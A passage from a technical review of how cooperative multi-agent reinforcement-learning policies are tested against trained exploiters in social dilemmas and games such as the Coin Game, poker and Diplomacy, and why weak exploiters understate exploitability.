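Here a is the agent's action, b the partner's action, b̂ the partner's predicted response to a, and α the weight on the partner's interests. Maximising this sum produces a cooperative policy. Subtracting the last term produces a policy that tries to hurt the partner. The method requires both players to have the same actions and similar interests, although their payoffs can differ in size.

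The full agent switches between the two policies. It keeps a running total of the value it has lost because of its partner's actions, compared with cooperative ones, and when the total passes a threshold it plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. Because RQA counts its own losses, it also responds to a partner that harms it without profiting, whereas amTFT counts the partner's gains. The length of RQA's punishment doesn't depend on how much the partner gained, so cheating may still be profitable.

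Morri and colleagues first paired the cooperative policy alone with a selfish learner trained by PPO, in three repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together get 4 each. If one hunts while the other forages, the hunter gets −1 and the forager gets 3. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.

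The table compares the measured scores, averaged over the last five episodes of training, with the scores an exact best response would produce against a partner that always hunts, always names 10 or always cooperates.

| Game | Mutual cooperation, each | Best response: partner / cooperator | Measured: PPO / cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 / 0 | 3.7 / 0.7 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 4 / 4 | 3.8 / 2.9 |
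| Traveler's Dilemma | 10 | 11 / 7 | 8.5 / 4.9 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the PPO partner gained 0.7 by exploiting the cooperator, which lost 2.3. The two players' scores add up to 4.4, but a round in which one exploits the other yields only 4 in total, so both must have cooperated in at least a fifth of the rounds. The PPO agent had not fully learned to exploit its partner or was still exploring. With full exploitation, the gain would be 1 and the loss 3.

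The Stag Hunt result is not exploitation in the sense used here, although Morri and colleagues include it as an example. Foraging alone earns less reward than hunting with a willing partner, so an agent playing a best response would hunt and the cooperator would lose nothing. The measured scores are consistent with a PPO agent that foraged in about a fifth of the rounds, which lowered both players' scores.

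In the Traveler's Dilemma, the PPO agent could have earned 10 by matching the cooperator or 11 by naming 9, but it earned 8.5, which suggests that it was naming 6 or 7. Its gain was therefore −1.5, a sign that training had not found a best response. The cooperator lost 5.1 points, but would have lost only 3 against a best response. The loss measured with an inaccurate exploiter can be higher than the best-response loss as well as lower.

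It's also unclear whether the cooperator's parameters were frozen. Morri and colleagues call it fixed, which could mean only that it never switched to the hostile policy.

Their test of the switching agent is clearer. They trained the cooperative and hostile policies in self-play, froze both, added the switching rule and trained a PPO agent against the resulting agent. They reported the two players' combined reward.

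| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with frozen RQA | PPO with RQA that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

Combined reward is usually a poor measure of exploitation because it doesn't show how the players split it. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, though, only mutual cooperation yields a total of 6, and each round of one-sided exploitation lowers that total by 2. An average of 5.99 means that exploitation occurred in at most about one round in 200, so the PPO agent's gain and the frozen agent's loss were both close to zero.

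The Traveler's Dilemma figure is more ambiguous. A partner that names 9 against 10 in every round is exploiting the other player, and the two still earn 18 together. The reported average of 19.3 has a standard deviation of 1.7, so this may have happened often in some runs. Morri and colleagues count any number above 8 as cooperation, so they would count both players as cooperating.

They chose PPO as the partner because they considered it the hardest to steer towards cooperation, since it had reached the lowest combined reward in self-play. But PPO's Traveler's Dilemma scores show that an algorithm that cooperates badly is not necessarily good at exploiting others.

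### Why CleanUp-Lite came out differently

Morri and colleagues also ran CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4×5 grid. As in the larger game, dirt in the river slows apple growth, and cleaning it earns no reward. A player can zap the other out of action for five rounds.

| Partner of the PPO agent | Apples PPO collected | Dirt PPO cleaned | Combined reward | Successful zaps by RQA in training |
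|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another PPO agent | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 | 14 ± 5 | |
| RQA, cooperative policy only | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 | 18 ± 5 | 6,000 ± 5,000 |
| RQA with switching | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 | 16 ± 2 | 12,000 ± 5,000 |

In the matrix games, a selfish partner became cooperative when the agent switched to a hostile policy. In CleanUp-Lite, the PPO agent cleaned somewhat more when it faced the switching agent, but the pair earned less than with the purely cooperative version. Morri and colleagues attribute this to the game having no single action that counts as defection, and to poor coordination reducing reward more than exploitation does. A player who neglects the river also hurts itself, because its own apples stop growing.

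Punishment hurts both players here as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a punishing player defects for a few rounds and the game then continues as before. Here, a player that has been zapped cannot clean, so dirt keeps accumulating and both players have fewer apples afterwards. The switching rule may also trigger for the wrong reason, because it responds to any shortfall in the agent's own expected value, which a clumsy partner can cause as easily as a selfish one.

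The differences in combined reward are small compared with the variation across the five runs, so the ranking of the two RQA agents is uncertain. The experiment also does not measure exploitability, because the RQA agent kept learning throughout and Morri and colleagues do not report how the two players divided the reward.

### Tests with scripted or pre-trained partners only

*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is one of two earlier studies of sequential social dilemmas that make claims about exploitation without training an exploiter. Its agent, SQLearner, learns partly from imagined episodes in which the current situation continues for several steps. In the Coin Game, SQLearner chooses at each step between the actions output by a cooperative network and a selfish one. When the red player was alone on the board, it took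 8.4% of the blue coins by following the cooperative network and 99.4% by following the selfish one. When two SQLearners trained together, nearly every coin went to the player of its color.

The researchers trained SQLearner against a constant defector and, separately, with a scripted partner that always cooperates. It learned to defect constantly in both runs. Any competent selfish learner would do the same, including learners that fail to cooperate with each other, so these runs can't show that SQLearner has a special ability to protect itself.

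Wang and colleagues built an agent that estimates how cooperative its partner is and adjusts its own cooperation accordingly. They tested it in the fruit-gathering game introduced by Leibo and colleagues and in the Apple-Pear game, where each player earns 1 point for its favourite fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 per move. The partner switched between pretrained cooperative and defecting policies after a fixed interval, which was 110 episodes in Apple-Pear and 300 in fruit gathering in the examples they show. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more than when the agent always defected.

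A partner that switches on a timetable is harder to handle than one that never changes, but it does not choose when to switch. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's estimate of its partner's cooperativeness became less accurate when the partner switched more quickly. In the fruit-gathering game, each new observation makes up 2% of the estimate. If a fully cooperative partner began to defect and the detection network noticed at once, the estimate would still need about 35 updates to fall by half. An exploiter could learn to defect briefly and return to cooperation before the agent reacted. Nobody has trained an exploiter against this agent, so the size of the weakness is unknown.

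### Foolproof Cooperative Learning and a frozen adaptive agent

Foolproof Cooperative Learning, a 2020 algorithm by Alexis Jacq and colleagues, is explicitly designed to prevent profitable exploitation. Its agents learn a shared estimate of the value of cooperation and use it to judge how cooperative their partner is. Morri and colleagues note that this requires agents to see each other's actions and rewards. *Kant-Q* (2026), which introduces a different algorithm for cooperation in symmetric games, says that Foolproof Cooperative Learning reaches efficient outcomes by retaliating against players who deviate, and that it is robust to such players, unlike Kant-Q.

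According to Morri and colleagues, Foolproof Cooperative Learning mostly prevents exploitation by a standard learning algorithm but produces cooperation only when it plays with copies of itself. If so, a selfish partner gains little, and Safety, as Lerer and Peysakhovich define it, would be close to zero. The tested policy would still earn much less than under mutual cooperation. amTFT did better in the retraining test, where the selfish Learner ended up cooperating.

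*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an exploiter test on an agent that adapts within an episode. The researchers first trained this agent against a pool of simple fixed strategies until it could identify the one it faced and switch to the best response. They then froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent, taking the larger share while leaving it enough incentive to cooperate.

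Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" partners gave in to extortion in the same way, so being able to adapt during an episode does not protect a policy from an exploiter. The frozen agent would probably look safe against an always-defect partner, because the best response to constant defection is to defect.

### Results by type of partner

The table gives the tested policy's own return unless it says otherwise. No cell in the random-partner column has a figure.

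| Tested policy and game | Random | Scripted defector | Selfishly pre-trained defector | Exploiter trained or searching against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator, Coin Game (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | None | None | −56, compared with 68 for mutual cooperation | Exploits it (learning curves only) |
| amTFT, Coin Game (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | None | None | −14, compared with 68 | Cooperates (learning curves only) |
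| BRS, Coin Game (Aghajohari and colleagues) | None | −0.11, compared with 0.34 | None | Cooperates, and both earn about 0.34 |
| POLA, Coin Game (Aghajohari and colleagues) | None | −0.03, compared with 0.34 | None | Earns more by defecting |
| RQA, cooperative policy only, Prisoner's Dilemma (Morri and colleagues) | None | None | None | 0.7, compared with 3 |
| RQA with switching, Prisoner's Dilemma (Morri and colleagues) | None | None | None | Combined reward 5.99 out of 6 |
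| Adaptive agent, fruit gathering and Apple-Pear (Wang and colleagues) | None | None | Earns more than an unconditional cooperator (partner alternates) | None |
| SQLearner, Coin Game | None | No figure for a frozen policy | None | None |

Several of these studies use random play, but only for training. Aghajohari and colleagues let a random player continue the game in short simulations, which show the BRS training partner how the agent reacts. Lerer and Peysakhovich mixed random moves into the games they used to train a network to estimate Q, and SQLearner's two networks learned from games between randomly initialised agents. None of the three studies reports how much a cooperative policy loses when its partner plays at random.

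The missing figures for random partners would probably be of little use for measuring exploitation. In the Coin Game, a partner that moves at random picks up coins of both colours by accident, so the tested policy's loss would depend largely on how fast it reached its own coins. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, losses to a random partner also could not distinguish tit-for-tat from win-stay-lose-shift.

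## Why a weak exploiter understates exploitability

Several exploiters in the Coin Game and the matrix games ended up cooperating with the policy they had trained against. An exploiter may do this because cooperation is its best response or because it failed to find anything better, and its score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

### What a trained exploiter can prove

Let ρ̂ be the exploiter that training produced. The best response earns the maximum over all the policies a partner could follow, and ρ̂ is one of them, so

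u₂(π, ρ̂) ≤ max_ρ u₂(π, ρ)

Subtracting u₂(π, κ) from both sides shows that the measured gain can never exceed the true gain, no matter which algorithm trained the exploiter or how badly it did. Dewey and colleagues call their exploiters' scores a lower bound for this reason, as does *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*.

The same inequality holds for any partner, including a random one, a scripted defector or a human. The best estimate of the gain therefore uses the highest return any partner has earned so far. These partners include the cooperating partner κ, so researchers can replace a negative gain from training with zero.

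The bound can fail if the exploiter's return is averaged over too few episodes, because a lucky average can exceed the true best-response return. The exploiter must also play against the tested policy itself, without information that a real partner would lack, and the reference cooperator κ must cooperate competently. If κ earns 2.9 points a round where a better cooperator would earn 3, even tit-for-tat will appear to have a gain of 0.1.

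More training can only raise the lower bound. The payoffs give a crude upper bound. A partner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can earn at most 5 points a round, so the gain is at most 2. Closing the gap between the bounds requires an exact calculation or a proof, such as the one Lerer and Peysakhovich gave for the idealised version of amTFT.

The damage any partner does is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because that loss is a maximum over partners. It is not always a lower bound on the best-response loss, because a poor exploiter can do more harm than a best response, as the PPO agent did in the Traveler's Dilemma. A weak exploiter understates the loss when it falls back on cooperation, which is easy to do in a social dilemma.

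### How a small shortfall can hide a large loss

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, define an ε-best response as a strategy that earns at most ε less than a best response. Suppose that training produces one. In a zero-sum game u₁ = −u₂, so

u₁(π, ρ̂) − u₁(π, ρ*) = u₂(π, ρ*) − u₂(π, ρ̂) ≤ ε

The left side is how much the test understates the tested policy's loss. An exploiter whose return is within 0.04 of the best possible therefore understates that loss by at most 0.04.

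In a general-sum game, the total W = u₁ + u₂ can change, and the same subtraction gives

u₁(π, ρ̂) − u₁(π, ρ*) = [W(π, ρ̂) − W(π, ρ*)] + [u₂(π, ρ*) − u₂(π, ρ̂)]

The second bracket is still at most ε. The first depends on how much the best response reduces the joint payoff, and ε does not bound that reduction.

Against win-stay-lose-shift, a nearly optimal exploiter can miss the entire loss. With a discount factor of 0.96, a partner earns 3.04 by always defecting and 3.00 by cooperating. An exploiter that settles for cooperation is 0.04, or about 1.3%, short of optimal, but the test would measure a loss of zero. The players' joint return is 6 under cooperation and 3.53 under constant defection, so the first bracket is 2.47. Adding the exploiter's 0.04 shortfall gives the true best-response loss of 2.51.

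An exploiter that falls slightly short of optimal can also overstate exploitability. If the temptation payoff is 4.9 instead of 5, constant defection against win-stay-lose-shift earns 2.99, 0.01 less than cooperation. Cooperation is then the best response and the true loss is 0, but an exploiter that always defects inflicts a loss of 2.51.

This problem affects only the best-response loss. The gain is a difference in the exploiter's own returns, so an ε-best response estimates it to within ε in any game. An exploiter trained to minimise u₁ also estimates the worst-case loss to within its own shortfall. But the best-response loss is measured in u₁ while the exploiter is trained on u₂, so nothing in its training makes u₁ accurate.

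One remedy is to report the loss for every run whose return is close to the highest, instead of only for the best run. Another is to give the exploiter a small reward for harm, as in the earlier method for breaking ties, but with enough weight to affect learning. If the exploiter's reward is u₂ − 0.1u₁, the advantage of constant defection over cooperation against win-stay-lose-shift grows from 0.04 to 0.29. Cooperation remains the best reply to tit-for-tat under this reward, so the change does not make every reciprocal policy look exploitable. However, the resulting exploiter is slightly malicious, which researchers should report.

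### Too little training

An undertrained exploiter earns less than it could. If it started from random behaviour, its return will often be below the cooperator's, and the negative gain reveals the problem. An exploiter that started as a copy of a cooperative policy earns the mutual-cooperation return from the first episode, so its gain gives no such warning. Its flat learning curve looks the same as that of an exploiter facing a policy that nobody can exploit.

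How long an exploiter needs to train depends on the policy being tested. Lerer and Peysakhovich's Learner made slow progress against a trained defector, and an exploiter can have the same difficulty with a reciprocal policy. A reciprocal policy plays like a defector while it punishes, so an inexperienced exploiter that triggers punishment early collects few coins and learns little from them. A fixed training length that is ample against an unconditional cooperator may be too short against a policy that retaliates.

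Timbers and colleagues saw the effect in Go, a zero-sum game. Their exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero agent however many simulations the agent ran before each move, but it took much longer when the agent ran more. If they had stopped every run when the exploiter first beat the weakest version, the strongest version would have looked safe. The exploiter won by steering the game to a final position that the agent's network wrongly evaluated as a win, so the agent passed, which ended the game in a loss.

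Training can also stall. Rewards in Liar's Poker are small, and Dewey and colleagues had to use an unusually high learning rate of 0.1 to keep their exploiters improving.

### Exploring against a policy that punishes

A learner discovers an exploit by trying it, and a policy that punishes defection lowers the return from the first tries. Against win-stay-lose-shift, an exploiter that defects once has to defect again to restore cooperation. Suppose it has so far learned only to cooperate, and defects by chance in one round out of ten. After its first defection, it cooperates while its opponent defects for an average of nine rounds, earning nothing, until another chance defection ends the punishment. Ignoring later chance defections, its return from the first defection onwards is 2.26, compared with 3 for continued cooperation, so defecting appears to lower its return by 0.74.

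If the exploiter already knew to answer defection with defection, the first defection would raise its return by only 0.003. Each such exploit would lower win-stay-lose-shift's return by 0.20, about 60 times as much. The exploiter therefore has to learn the second step of the exploit while the first still looks like a mistake, and the reward for the complete exploit is so small that ordinary training noise could hide it.

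*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* reports that training became unstable when the exploiter's choices grew too predictable. The researchers could not compute the usual bonus for unpredictability exactly because a player has so many possible moves, so they estimated it from samples, a step they describe as critical.

### Stealing just below the threshold

A reciprocal policy with a punishment threshold lets its partner defect a limited amount without being punished. For example, a simple policy in the style of amTFT for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates and keeps a running total of what its partner gains by defecting. Each defection adds 2 to the total, because the partner earns 5 points instead of 3. When the total passes 10, the policy defects for 13 rounds. The partner loses 26 points, more than twice the 12 it gained. The policy then resets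 the total to zero and cooperates again.

A partner can defect five times before the total passes 10. With a discount factor of 0.96, the best response is to defect in the first five rounds and then cooperate for the rest of the game. A sixth defection would trigger the punishment, and the partner would lose more from it than it could recover by stealing another five times afterwards.

| Partner | Partner's return | Tested policy's loss |
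|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.00 | 0 |
| Always defects | 2.61 | 2.40 |
| Defects at random in about one round in 13, and throughout any punishment | 3.08 | 0.28 |
| Defects five times, then cooperates | 3.37 | 0.55 |

A test with an always-defect partner would suggest that defection doesn't pay, since it earns 0.39 less than cooperation. The true gain is 0.37.

In the third row, the exploiter has too little memory. To stop after five thefts, it needs a count of its thefts, which the last round's outcome does not include. An exploiter that observes only whether the policy is currently punishing has to steal at some fixed rate while the policy cooperates. The best rate is about one round in 13, which gives a gain of 0.08, less than a quarter of the true figure.

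Exploration is also a problem here. An untrained exploiter that steals in half of the cooperative rounds earns about 2.80, so its early experience teaches it to steal less. An exploiter that cannot count, or has not yet learned to, could end up with a gain near 0.08. One that stops stealing would have a gain of zero.

The allowance grows with the threshold. In an endless game without discounting, a partner that avoids punishment can gain at most as many extra points as the threshold permits. The tested policy loses more than the partner gains. With each defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner gains 2 points and the policy loses 3. In the Coin Game, the thief gains 1 point from a stolen coin and the owner can lose 3 (the coin itself and the penalty of 2), so a threshold of 5 points would allow a loss of up to 15 in an episode without punishment. Policies with noisier estimates need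 higher thresholds, so they will tend to have larger allowances.

### Planning horizons that are too short

An exploiter that looks only one round ahead always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It earns 1.31 against tit-for-two-tats, for a measured gain of −1.69, although the true gain is 1.02. Looking two rounds ahead is enough to find the best response, because the exploiter then takes into account that a second consecutive defection makes tit-for-two-tats defect in the next round.

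In longer games, an exploiter may need to plan much further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.0066. An exploiter that could give up 1 point now to gain 100 points 500 steps later would value those 100 points at only 0.66, so it would not give up the 1 point. In a game like Cleanup, where a player's work in one part of the map affects the apple supply much later, an exploit might well require giving up reward early to gain more later.

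Raising the discount factor isn't always an option, as Lerer and Peysakhovich found when their retraining in Pong proved unstable. Lowering it to stabilise training produces an exploiter that may be optimal for a more impatient player. That exploiter gives a correct lower bound on exploitability only if the researcher evaluates it at the original discount factor, and the bound may be loose.

### Poker results beside exact values

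The best evidence on how much trained exploiters miss comes from zero-sum games, some of which are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. They also compared their method with local best response, Lisý and Bowling's one-action search, on three simple strategies in two-player Texas hold'em.

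Each figure below is the sum of the exploiter's winnings in the two seats. Hold'em figures are in big blinds per game, and percentages are shares of the exact value.

| Game and tested policy | Exact best response | Learned exploiter with a neural network | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, random play | 4.74 | 4.07 (86%) | |
| Leduc poker, agent trained by reinforcement learning | 4.78 | 4.46 (93%) | |
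| Liar's Dice, random play | 1.56 | 1.47 (94%) | |
| Liar's Dice, agent trained by reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 1.53 (97%) | |
| Hold'em, always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (100%) |
| Hold'em, always call | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| Hold'em, random play | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

In Leduc poker, the learned exploiter found 99.6% of the exact value against random play when it used a table with a separate entry for each situation, but 86% when it used a neural network. Larger games require a neural network, so some of this error will carry over to them, and nobody can measure how much.

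Neither method is stronger against every opponent. Local best response assumes that the opponent will call for the rest of the hand. This is exactly right for a player that always calls but a poor guide to random play, which takes several steps of planning to exploit fully. The learned exploiter nearly matches the exact value against random play but misses almost a third of what it could win from a player that always calls. The learned exploiter alone would have made the always-call strategy look only 0.11 more exploitable than the always-fold strategy, when the real difference is 0.83.

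A strong opponent can be an even worse substitute for an exploiter. Timbers and colleagues played their reinforcement-learning agents against strategies computed by an equilibrium-finding algorithm. In Leduc poker, the computed strategy was almost unexploitable, but it won only 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, it won 87%. An equilibrium strategy is hard to exploit, but it does not adjust to an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a random player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

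In chess, the exploiter beat an AlphaZero agent that had trained for 50,000 updates but learned nothing against versions that had trained for 100,000 or more. Those later agents could still be beaten. The trained network on its own lost to the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, and even with search the agent could not beat any setting above level 5. Timbers and colleagues repeated the experiment three times and got similar results each time, so agreement between runs was not evidence that the exploiters had found every weakness.

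### Diplomacy and Liar's Poker

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and an exploiter usually plays one country against six copies of the tested policy. An agent no better than the others scores one seventh, or 14.3%.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* tests three training methods with two exploiters. Both sample a few possible sets of moves by the other players and choose the best reply from a list of candidate moves. The "few-shot" exploiter takes its candidates from a network that imitates human players, and its estimates of how good a position is from an unrelated training run. The best exploiter the researchers found also takes candidates from the tested policy, and uses that policy's position estimates instead.

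The first method, IBR, trains each version of the agent to beat the previous one. FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 train against a mixture of all earlier versions, but FPPI-1 keeps imitating its old replies, while FPPI-2 imitates only the latest. The table shows how much more the exploiter scores than an equal player would.

| Tested agent | Few-shot, 1 sample | Few-shot, 4 samples | Best found, 1 sample | Best found, 4 samples |
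|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.341 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.107 | 0.262 | 0.177 | 0.364 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.021 | 0.140 | 0.223 | 0.411 |

The IBR agent looks almost impossible to exploit in the first column and very exploitable in the last, though only the exploiter has changed. The ranking also changes, since the few-shot exploiter makes FPPI-1 look the most exploitable by a wide margin, but the best exploiter does better against FPPI-2 than against FPPI-1. Scores were still rising as the number of samples grew, so even the last column probably understates how exploitable the agents are.

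As the agents trained, they became harder for the few-shot exploiter to beat, but the strongest exploit the researchers found changed little. A developer who tracked only the few-shot exploiter's results would have concluded that training was removing the agents' weaknesses, when it may only have been making them harder to find with a few samples.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* trained exploiters against a "blueprint" network that imitates human play and a clone network that imitates SearchBot, an agent that searches before each move. The exploiters scored at least 54% against the blueprint and at least 42% against the clone. SearchBot needed at least a minute per turn, so training an exploiter against it was impractical. The researchers argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its clone. This is plausible because the clone is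 weaker, but they did not measure it.

Two leading human players also looked for weaknesses in 35 games against each agent. They scored 22.5% against the blueprint, 8 points above an equal share, while the trained exploiter was about 40 points above. They scored 5.7% against SearchBot, so they could not exploit it, but this is weak evidence that a trained exploiter couldn't, given how much they had missed in the blueprint.

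Even 54% looks low beside another result in the same paper. An agent that looked one turn ahead, assuming that everyone else would play the blueprint, scored 69.3% against six copies of it. The comparison is imperfect, since the researchers had the blueprint choose its moves more randomly in the exploiter test because that made it hardest to exploit. But a search that needed no further training did at least as well as the trained exploiter, which suggests that the exploiter was not close to a best response.

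The choice of algorithm had a large effect in the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where an equal player wins half the time. Bakhtin and colleagues tested an agent that had won 87% of the available points in 26 games against top human players. An actor-critic exploiter won 77.0% against it. A second exploiter started from the agent's own networks and continued with the agent's training method, altered to learn a best response instead of an equilibrium. It won 90.5%. A restricted version of this exploiter, which could improve its estimates of positions but not learn new candidate moves, won 65.7%. Measured from 50%, the actor-critic exploiter found two thirds of the advantage that the second exploiter found, and the restricted version found less than 40%.

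The most recent case is Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, where a player can win at most 2 units per round, Dewey and colleagues' exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. They conclude that Solly became less exploitable as it trained. That may be right, but every exploiter trained for the same million steps, and the Diplomacy results show that a policy can appear to improve against a fixed exploiter while the strongest known exploit remains about as effective. They also tried a larger network, which rules out the explanation that their exploiters were too small. A longer run or a different algorithm might still have found more, and they do not compare any exploiter with an exact best response.

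### Checks that expose a weak exploiter

The easiest check is to compare the exploiter with every other partner that has played with the tested policy. If a scripted defector, a random player, a cooperator or a simple search gets a higher return, the exploiter is not a best response, and the higher return should replace its score. The one-turn search in Diplomacy shows why this check is useful even after a long training run. In a social dilemma, the scripted partners should include some that cheat only some of the time, such as one that steals a few times and stops, one that alternates and one that defects only near the end. If the only comparison were with a partner that always defects, an exploiter that had missed the theft allowance in the threshold example would pass the check.

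Researchers can also run the whole training procedure in a small game where they know the answer. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter should recover the exact gains worked out earlier against the four strategies. Playing tit-for-two-tats tests whether the exploiter has enough memory. Playing win-stay-lose-shift tests whether it can detect a gain of 0.04, and the loss measured there shows whether it settled for cooperation. If the procedure fails in the small game, that is a good reason to distrust its results in a large one. Passing doesn't guarantee that it will work in a large game, as the drop from 99.6% to 86% in Leduc poker shows.

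A version of the same test works in games that are too big to solve. A researcher can plant a weakness in a copy of the tested policy, for example by making it tolerate more defection before it punishes, and check whether the exploiter finds it. The amount of extra defection tolerated gives a rough target for the exploiter's gain.

Learning curves show whether the exploiter was still improving when training stopped. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* plots the exploiter's score against training time, averaged over six runs. If the curve is still rising, a larger training budget will raise the bound. A flat curve is harder to interpret because it can also mean that the exploiter learned nothing, as happened with the chess exploiters. In a social dilemma, the plot should show both u₁ and u₂, because two exploiters whose returns level off at the same value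 may inflict very different losses.

Training several exploiters from different random starting points guards against bad luck. The highest return among them is the one that matters, and researchers should measure that exploiter again on fresh episodes. Changing the starting point does little about a weakness that all the runs share, so it's also worth varying the algorithm, memory length and discount factor. The results from France against Austria suggest that an exploiter built from the tested policy's own training method is a good second candidate. If runs with almost the same return produce different losses, researchers should report the whole range.

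The search is easier when it starts from a known exploit. For example, an exploiter that beat an earlier version of the policy, or a similar policy from another run, can continue training against the new one. For cases where nothing the exploiter tries at first works, Timbers and colleagues suggest first training its network on games that the tested agents play against each other. In a social dilemma, this has the same drawback as starting from a copy of a cooperative policy.

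A claim that nobody could exploit a policy needs to state how many steps and runs the exploiter had, how much computing power it used, and what access it had to the policy. A million steps is few compared with the billions of hands on which Solly trained. Timbers and colleagues propose treating the amount of training needed to find an exploit as a separate measure, because it distinguishes an agent that loses to one clever line of play from an agent that loses to everyone. A plot of the exploiter's gain against its training budget would show readers both how much it gained and how much training that took, and let them decide which budget matches the partners that the policy is likely to meet.

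## What a test on a frozen policy leaves out

A better exploiter brings the measured gain closer to the true gain, but even the true gain describes an artificial situation. The exploiter can practise without limit against an exact copy of a policy that never changes, usually in a two-player game. Outside the test, the policy may keep learning, its partners may have met it only a few times, and it may face several at once.

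### Policies, memories and learning rules

Let θₖ be an agent's parameters during its k-th episode and hₖ a record of what happened in that episode. A learning rule f turns one set of parameters into the next:

θₖ₊₁ = f(θₖ, hₖ)

The usual test switches off the update rule f, so the policy's parameters stay the same. Researchers can also leave f running, so that the parameters can change during the test and only the rule stays fixed.

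| What researchers freeze | What still changes | What the exploiter has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| A policy without memory | Nothing | The state of the game |
| A policy with memory | The memory, within an episode | The game and the memory |
| A learning rule | The memory and the parameters, over many episodes | The game, the memory and the parameters |

The reasoning that made a frozen policy part of the exploiter's environment also applies to the last row. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out that influencing a learning partner is a single-agent problem as long as the partner's learning algorithm stays constant. The partner's parameters are then another hidden part of the state, and each of the exploiter's training episodes has to span many episodes of the game.

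Freezing a policy can make it look more or less exploitable than it would be if it kept learning. An unconditional cooperator that kept learning from its own reward would probably stop cooperating with an exploiter, so the frozen test overstates the exploiter's long-run gains. The test can also understate exploitability, because an agent that learns from its partner's behaviour can be influenced by that partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy that always defects never earns less than the mutual-defection payoff, but a selfish learner can earn less than that for a long time because it will sometimes cooperate while learning.

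### An agent that adapts within an episode

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* describes an experiment in which a new agent learned to extort a frozen one. This experiment belongs in the middle row of the table. The frozen agent was a recurrent network with 128 memory units that played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. It had trained against memory-one strategies whose five probabilities (one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous round) were drawn at random. Freezing fixed its parameters, but it could still identify a partner's strategy and adapt to it.

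The researchers ran the experiment with two learning algorithms. Mutual cooperation earns 1 point a round. The exploiter earned about 1.25 with A2C, an actor-critic method, and about 0.9 with a method that trains a network to predict how the game will continue and simulates 15 rounds before each move.

A player can average 1.25 only by defecting against a cooperating partner in at least a quarter of the rounds, which leaves the partner with at most 0.5. The A2C exploiter therefore reduced its victim's payoff by at least half relative to mutual cooperation. A payoff of 0.9 is not enough on its own to show extortion, since two cooperators each earn more than that. The evidence of extortion in that case is that the exploiter earned more than its partner.

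It isn't clear why the A2C exploiter did better. The researchers suggest that its victim may have been easier to exploit or that A2C may have found a better exploiter. Training both exploiters against both victims would separate these explanations, but each exploiter trained only against a victim that had learned by the same method. The A2C exploiter's behaviour was irregular within an episode, which the researchers take as a sign of a complex strategy aimed at that particular victim.

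These figures are not gains over a cooperator in the sense defined earlier. An agent that best-responds to fixed strategies should defect against a partner that always cooperates, leaving that partner with close to −1. Relative to that score, even an exploiter that only reached mutual cooperation would show a gain of nearly 2. The frozen agent is not a cooperative policy, and the experiment is evidence about adaptation, specifically that a partner can steer a best-responding agent by making cooperation on unfair terms its best response.

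Vulnerability to extortion may help cooperation develop. When two of the extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative, although some A2C pairs later fell back into mutual defection. In the main experiment, agents that trained against both random strategies and other learners ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only with other learners, or that received information identifying their opponent, ended up defecting. On this account, agents cooperate because each can pressure the other, so a developer who removed this vulnerability entirely might also prevent cooperation from developing.

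### Exploiting an agent while it learns

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained an agent called SHAPER to exploit learners over many episodes. Its partner was an ordinary selfish learner that updated its policy by PPO after every episode. SHAPER kept its memory between episodes and updated its parameters only after a series of episodes, called a trial. It was trained to maximize its total return over the trial, so it could give up points early if this made the partner more useful later.

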